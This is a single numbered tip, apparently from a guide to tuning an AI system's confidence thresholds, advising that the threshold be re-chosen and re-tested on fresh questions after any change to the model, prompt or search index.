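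10. **Test again after each change.** A new model, prompt or search index can change both the confidence scores and what the action does, so choose the threshold again and use fresh questions for the final test.
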